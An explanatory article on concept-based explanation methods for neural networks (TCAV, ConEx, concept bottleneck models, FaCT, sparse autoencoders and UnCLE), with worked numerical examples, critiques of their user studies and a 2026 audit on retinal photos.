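Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. Images that share a property, such as stripes, tend to have similar activations. A concept activation vector is the direction in which the activations of striped images differ from those of other images. Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with TCAV, which finds the direction by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, simply subtract one group's average from the other's:

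v = μ(stripes) − μ(others)

The sensitivity of a prediction to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a stands for the activations of image x, and h(a) is the class score the rest of the network computes from them. The gradient ∇h(a) holds the derivative of that score with respect to each activation. The dot means to multiply matching entries and add up the products. If v has length 1, S(x) is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move slightly towards "stripes".

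Suppose a layer has only two activations. Striped images average (5, 6) and other images average (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4), which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. For one zebra photo, the derivatives of the "zebra" score with respect to the two activations are 0.5 and −0.1. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, so moving the activations slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise the score.

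TCAV's usual score is the share of a class's images that have a positive sensitivity. If four zebra photos have sensitivities of 0.22, 0.31, 0.05 and −0.10, the TCAV score is 0.75. The score describes the class "zebra", not any one prediction, and it would mislead if applied to the fourth photo, whose sensitivity is negative. It also doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity, so 0.05 counts as much as 0.31.

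The sensitivity for a single photo is local, but it measures only the response to a tiny change, and it can be positive even if the photo contains no stripes. ConEx comes closer to explaining one prediction. It maps where a concept appears in the photo, blanks out that region and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If hiding a hornbill's yellow beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

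The vector also depends on the example images. Elisha and colleagues measured how well their vectors matched the activations of new examples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Vectors from cut-out concepts, such as the beak alone, scored 0.68 on average, while vectors from whole images scored 0.59 because the background is included in the average. In a separate test, using 10 examples per group instead of 100 lowered the match from 0.69 to 0.55.

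In TCAV, the user has to collect the examples. ConEx automates this by having the language model GPT-4o list typical attributes of each class. A second model searches the photos for these attributes, and ConEx drops those that are rarely found or that cover too little of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for the ImageNet photo collection. Both methods need access to the network's activations, so they cannot explain a black box.

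### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model turns the image into concept scores and computes the class from those scores alone. The last step is usually a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight. Suppose a photo scores 0.9 for stripes, 0.5 for a mane and 0.1 for water, and the weights for "zebra" are 2, 1 and −1. The contributions come directly from the model, not from a surrogate that could fit it badly, so 1.8, 0.5 and −0.1 add up to the model's actual score of 2.2.

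Early concept-based explainers required people to label the concepts in the training images. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of features and express a network's activations as a combination of a few of them. One autoencoder learns 2,048 features of whole images, such as "street", and another learns 8,192 features of small patches, such as "crosswalk". A table links each whole-image feature to the patch features that make it up. A separate program then names the features.

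Users can also edit the concepts. In one example, the model mistook a bicycle's water bottle for a disk brake. When the researchers strengthened the feature "flask" in the region of the bottle, the prediction shifted towards the right class.

Concept bottlenecks tend to reduce accuracy somewhat. Benou and Riklin Raviv list ImageNet accuracies from 68.0% to 79.5% for nine concept-based models, with their own at 78.4%. An ordinary final layer on the same network reached 80.2%. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, one bottleneck model slightly outperformed the ordinary layer.

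The sum is exact only from the concepts to the class. The network's computation of a concept's score from pixels, such as 0.9 for stripes, can remain as opaque as before. FaCT addresses this with layers whose combined effect on any given image equals a weighted sum, so the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's score and the concepts' contributions add up to the class score. For one photo of a school bus, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the same networks without concepts.

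A hospital can choose a concept bottleneck model when it buys or trains a new classifier, but it cannot use one to explain the flu classifier it already has, because the bottleneck model would be a different classifier.

### LIME with concepts as its units

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents UnCLE, a three-step framework that leaves the black-box model unchanged but changes what LIME switches on and off.

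It first extracts concepts from the input. For a photo, a segmentation model outlines the objects. For a film review, a language model proposes concepts that a professional reviewer might consider, such as an exciting plot or believable characters.

Next, UnCLE draws random rows of 1s and 0s, as LIME does, but each entry stands for a concept. A generative model turns each row into an input. For text, DeepSeek-V3 writes a sentence that has the concepts marked 1 and lacks those marked 0. For photos, an image generator paints over the removed objects, following the instruction "Integrate this area into the background of the image."

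UnCLE then queries the classifier on these new inputs and fits LIME's usual linear surrogate to the scores. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to four rewritten reviews:

| Exciting plot | Believable characters | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The fit is 0.2 + 0.5 · plot + 0.2 · characters, so the user sees "exciting plot +0.5" and "believable characters +0.2" instead of a list of words.

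The same edits work with other explainers. Liu and colleagues combined them with Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE, which fits a decision tree and derives rules and counterfactuals from it.

The method works only if the generative model follows its instructions. Liu and colleagues checked this with automatic detectors and report that an average of 96.8% of the edited inputs met the requirements, with accuracies between 94.7% and 98.1% for the two generators they used. With 1,000 copies per explanation, the average error rate would leave about 30 with a wrong entry in their row, which is unlikely to change the weights much unless the errors follow a pattern.

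They also report that UnCLE improved fidelity by an average of 56.8% across the four explainers. This must be a relative gain, because the absolute gains were smaller. To test LIME, they removed the parts of the input with the largest weights and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The average fall was 16 percentage points larger with concepts as units. For one image classifier, the fall grew from 44.0 to 62.2 points. With concepts, Anchors' rules also covered 11.2 points more of the altered inputs and were 13.0 points more precise.

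The result for LIME may make the concepts look somewhat better than they are, because the test removes a given share of the units, whatever share of the picture they cover. Superpixels are all fairly small, but an object can fill half the photo, and deleting half a photo lowers most scores.

UnCLE is also slower. Explaining a photo took 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.4 for ordinary LIME.

### Can people use UnCLE's explanations?

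Liu and colleagues tested two forms of UnCLE explanation on 18 graduate students who knew machine learning but not explainable AI. In each trial, a student saw a photo, an image classifier's label for it and one explanation, followed by five versions of the photo with some concepts changed. For each version, students said whether the classifier would keep its label in one task, and whether it would change its label in the other. Each student completed ten trials per task.

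The study compared UnCLE with EAC, a method that gives weights to the objects in a photo. UnCLE provided an Anchors rule in the first task and a LORE counterfactual in the second.

| Task | Explanation | Answered "yes" | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the label stay the same? | EAC's weights | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Will the label stay the same? | UnCLE's rule | 60.0% | 72.0% |
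| Will the label change? | EAC's weights | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Will the label change? | UnCLE's counterfactual | 36.1% | 97.0% |

These students predicted a classifier's outputs, which makes the test more informative than a rating. But both explanations consisted of concepts, and none of the students saw UnCLE's version of LIME, so the test cannot show whether concepts are better than superpixels.

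The form of the explanations also favoured UnCLE. It gave students a rule that the classifier would answer "space shuttle" if the highlighted area remained. Students were asked whether the classifier would give that answer, so they only had to check whether the area was still there. With EAC, they had to add up positive and negative weights and guess how large a total was enough for that answer.

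The sample was also unusual, because the researchers first gave candidates an explanation that contradicted common sense and kept only those who followed it. This ensured that participants used the explanation and not their own knowledge, but many real users would not pass this screening. An answer of "no" could also mean either a definite prediction or that the participant could not tell, so the scores don't measure what participants knew when they answered "no".

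### User tests of ConEx, FaCT and sparse autoencoders

Three other recent methods come with user studies. None of them asked people to predict a model's output.

| | ConEx | FaCT | Local-global sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 38 | 32 |
| Matching or naming | Matched a highlighted concept to one of five; described concepts in a word or two | No | Chose the best label for a highlighted region |
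| Judging or rating | Judged whether concepts were recognisable; rated sets of concepts | Rated concepts from 1 to 5 | Judged whether a region was part of a named object |
| Predicting the model | No | No | No |
| Comparison | Two other concept methods | The network's own units; concepts without heat maps | Links based on how often features occur together; another naming method |

In the ConEx study, participants saw a photo with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. They chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, two rival methods. Even with ConEx, the best of the three, they recognised only 70.5% of the concepts. In a separate exercise, they rated sets of ConEx's concepts for ten classes at 7.9 to 8.5 out of 10 for clarity, meaningfulness and fit with the class.

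The FaCT study showed volunteers ten images that strongly activated a concept and asked how interpretable and consistent the concept was. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the network's own units. Some volunteers also saw a heat map under each image, marking the pixels behind the concept. The heat maps raised ratings by about half a point for concepts from early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as curves.

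The published comparison probably overstates the gain from adding heat maps, because it includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without them. Some of these concepts will have scored low only because they happened to get strict raters, and a second group would rate them higher even without heat maps. Still, the result is a reason to treat concepts and heat maps as complementary, since a heat map can show people what a concept refers to.

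Benou and Riklin Raviv asked participants whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named object, such as a burrito. Participants accepted more of the links that the researchers' method had learned than of the links based on how often two features occurred together. In a second survey, on 15 features that the researchers' method and an older program, CLIP-Dissect, had labelled differently, people preferred the researchers' labels.

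People need to recognise the concepts in these explanations to use them. But someone can recognise stripes and a mane and still not know how much each affects the model's output, or how the model will classify a striped horse.

### Direct comparisons with saliency maps

Few experiments have compared concepts with saliency maps by asking people to predict or judge a model. Akula and colleagues ran one, with mixed results. TCAV, which named features without a contrast, led LIME by only three or four correct answers out of 96. Named features clearly beat pixels only when both came with a contrast, and the researchers had removed unclear features by hand.

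In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with a flawed dog-breed classifier, TCAV did better than SmoothGrad's saliency maps only among people who had been warned and so already had something to look for.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) cites an experiment with two networks that classified photos with a caption at the bottom. One network relied on the object in the photo and the other on the caption, and 50 people had to work out which was which. With saliency maps, 52% were right, barely better than chance. According to the paper, people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores.

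That account probably overstates the evidence. In the original experiment, participants seem to have seen only saliency maps, and the researchers themselves compared TCAV's scores with the known answer. TCAV also had an advantage because someone had already named the caption as a concept to test, so answering the question only required checking which of two numbers was larger.

*Bridging the Gap* (2020) compared concept-based explanations with saliency maps in a game, using them to show players why a move had failed. It then measured how quickly people finished the game themselves. This tests whether they had learned the game's rules, but not whether they could predict a classifier's output.

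Alqaraawi and colleagues found that saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a model's output, so concepts need to help only slightly more to do better. But reading concepts takes effort too. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 people tried to predict a model's output for photos. One group saw ten example images. The other groups got explanations containing 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and had to find the concepts in the photo themselves and combine them using the explanation. Benou and Riklin Raviv's bottleneck has about 64 active whole-image concepts per photo. A display could show only the largest few, but then the contributions would no longer add up to the score, and the same problem confused the first readers of LIME's charts.

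Tests that use language models in place of people have not filled the gap in the evidence, because Poché and colleagues found that a dummy explanation could beat every real concept-based method.

### Are they the model's concepts?

A list of concepts can leave out whatever the model relies on. LIME showed early on that a classifier told atheism from Christianity by words such as "Posting". Suppose a concept-level explainer described the same texts by topics such as prayer, evolution and church history. "Posting" is not a topic, so it would not appear. The user would see only sensible reasons, and the classifier's weakness would be harder to notice than before.

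Liu and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by deleting some of the concepts at random. UnCLE's fidelity fell less than that of rival methods. But losing a random concept is less serious than losing the one that decides the prediction, and an extractor that produces the concepts a film critic would use will consistently miss the same kind of concept.

Concepts can also capture properties of a whole image, which superpixels miss. LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia photos "retro", because the tone is not confined to any one patch. A generative model can recolour the whole photo, so an explainer could treat "sepia" as a unit with its own weight. Liu and colleagues built a version of UnCLE that uses attributes such as colour and texture, but a person or program still has to list the right attribute.

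Sparse autoencoders learn features from the network itself instead of relying on a preset list of concepts, but a network may use features that people have no word for. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts in early layers that were active in every image. Deleting only these concepts sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that they represent an average image, which the autoencoder needs to reconstruct the activations. An exact account of the network therefore has to include them, even though an "average image" concept doesn't help a user understand why the network classified a photo as a school bus.

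Bottleneck models have a different weakness, which *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) discusses as leakage. A concept score can carry hidden information about the class. Suppose a flu model must base its prediction on a score for "sneezing". It could learn to output 0.71 for sneezing patients with flu and 0.74 for sneezing patients with hay fever. The last layer could use this difference to separate the two illnesses, while the explanation would show only that sneezing mattered. Restricting the scores to 0 and 1 would prevent this form of leakage, but would probably reduce accuracy.

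### What else did the edit change?

UnCLE's explanations depend on a second model. The reported 96.8% is the share of edits in which concepts were present or absent as requested, and it doesn't measure whether an edit also changed something else.

In the invented film example, "exciting plot" had a weight of +0.5. Suppose the sentiment model's score depends only on enthusiastic words, and the language model writes "gripping" or "thrilling" whenever it is asked for an exciting plot. Every edit would be correct, and the surrogate would fit perfectly. But the weight would measure the effect of the enthusiastic words, and a user would wrongly expect a high score for a dry summary of an exciting plot.

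The edited sentences may also have little in common with the original review. UnCLE's published prompt specifies a sentence "similar to a given sentence", but it has blanks only for the dataset, its description and the concepts. If the software uses the prompt as published, the generator never receives the review. The explanation would then describe how the classifier treats film reviews with these concepts in general, and would be much less local than LIME's.

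Defenders of generative edits can answer that deleting features has side effects too. Ordinary LIME feeds the classifier photos with blank patches and sentences with missing words, which it would rarely receive in use. A photo edited to show the street without the child is a fairer test of what the child contributed. Liu and colleagues also repeated some tests with other generators, and average fidelity stayed between 90.3% and 92.6%. This shows that the method does not depend on one particular generator, but the generators could still share a tendency that affects the results. Most language models, for example, would probably describe an exciting plot in exciting words.

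### Labels that say too much

People are unsure what a bright patch on a heat map means, whereas a label such as "yellow beak" sounds definite even if it is wrong. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people drew conclusions that simple charts did not support, and a word gives them more material for such conclusions than a bar does.

Automatic naming makes many errors. CLIP-Dissect compares a feature's activations with descriptions of whole images, so it may label a feature for licence plates "car". Benou and Riklin Raviv match labels to individual patches to avoid this. They tested both methods on 40 object parts with a vocabulary of 51 labels, using perfect outlines drawn by people in place of learned features.

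| Naming method | Correct label | Named the whole object instead of the part |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 15 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Patch-level matching | 18 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Even the better method was wrong more often than right, although the test conditions were easier than those in practice. If a feature that responds to side mirrors is labelled "car", a user will expect the model to recognise a car photographed from behind.

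The usual remedy is to show the evidence next to the label. ConEx and FaCT both mark the region where a concept appears, and FaCT also shows other images that activate it. This lets a reader notice that the "car" region contains only a mirror. Like the factory workers and radiologists who benefited from heat maps, the reader can look at the marked spot and check it, which a list of words alone would not allow.

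### How stable are concept-level explanations?

Working with a few concepts removes one source of LIME's instability. Four concepts can be on or off in only 16 combinations, so an explainer can try them all instead of sampling, while 20 superpixels have over a million. UnCLE's results still vary because the generative model may write a different sentence for the same combination and the extractor may propose different concepts next time. Results from concept activation vectors depend on the example images and the choice of layer.

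Mollapour and colleagues published an audit in July 2026 that treats concept explanations as claims to test. They used 40 retinal photos from four public datasets and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They obtained the concepts both by outlining them with the segmentation model MedSAM and by asking a vision-language model a fixed question about them. They then blacked out parts of each photo in 50 combinations and recorded how the answers changed.

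If an explanation is faithful, hiding more of the blood vessels should change the answer about them more. The researchers measured this as a correlation, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. For the vision-language model, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 for vessels in all four datasets, but only between 0.18 and 0.45 for lesions. For MedSAM, the correlation for vessels ranged from 0.13 to 0.50 across datasets. Only 3 of MedSAM's 12 correlations were statistically significant, although ten photos per dataset are too few to detect weak relationships.

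In another test, researchers added a date or a hospital logo, which have no medical meaning, to the photos. They compared the explanations before and after with the Jaccard index, which is 1 if the explanation doesn't change.

| Concept | Source | With a date | With a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | MedSAM | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Blood vessels | MedSAM | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
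| Lesions | Vision-language model | 0.98 to 1.00 | Up to 1.00 |

A logo in the picture changed much of the explanation for blood vessels but hardly affected some of the others. Each system's reliability depended on the concept, the dataset and the kind of disturbance, so no single score could describe it. A developer would have to check each concept separately before showing it to doctors.

The audit tested only the systems that extract the concepts. It included no classifier that diagnoses disease, so it cannot show whether a diagnosis would depend on the vessels, the lesions or something nobody had listed.
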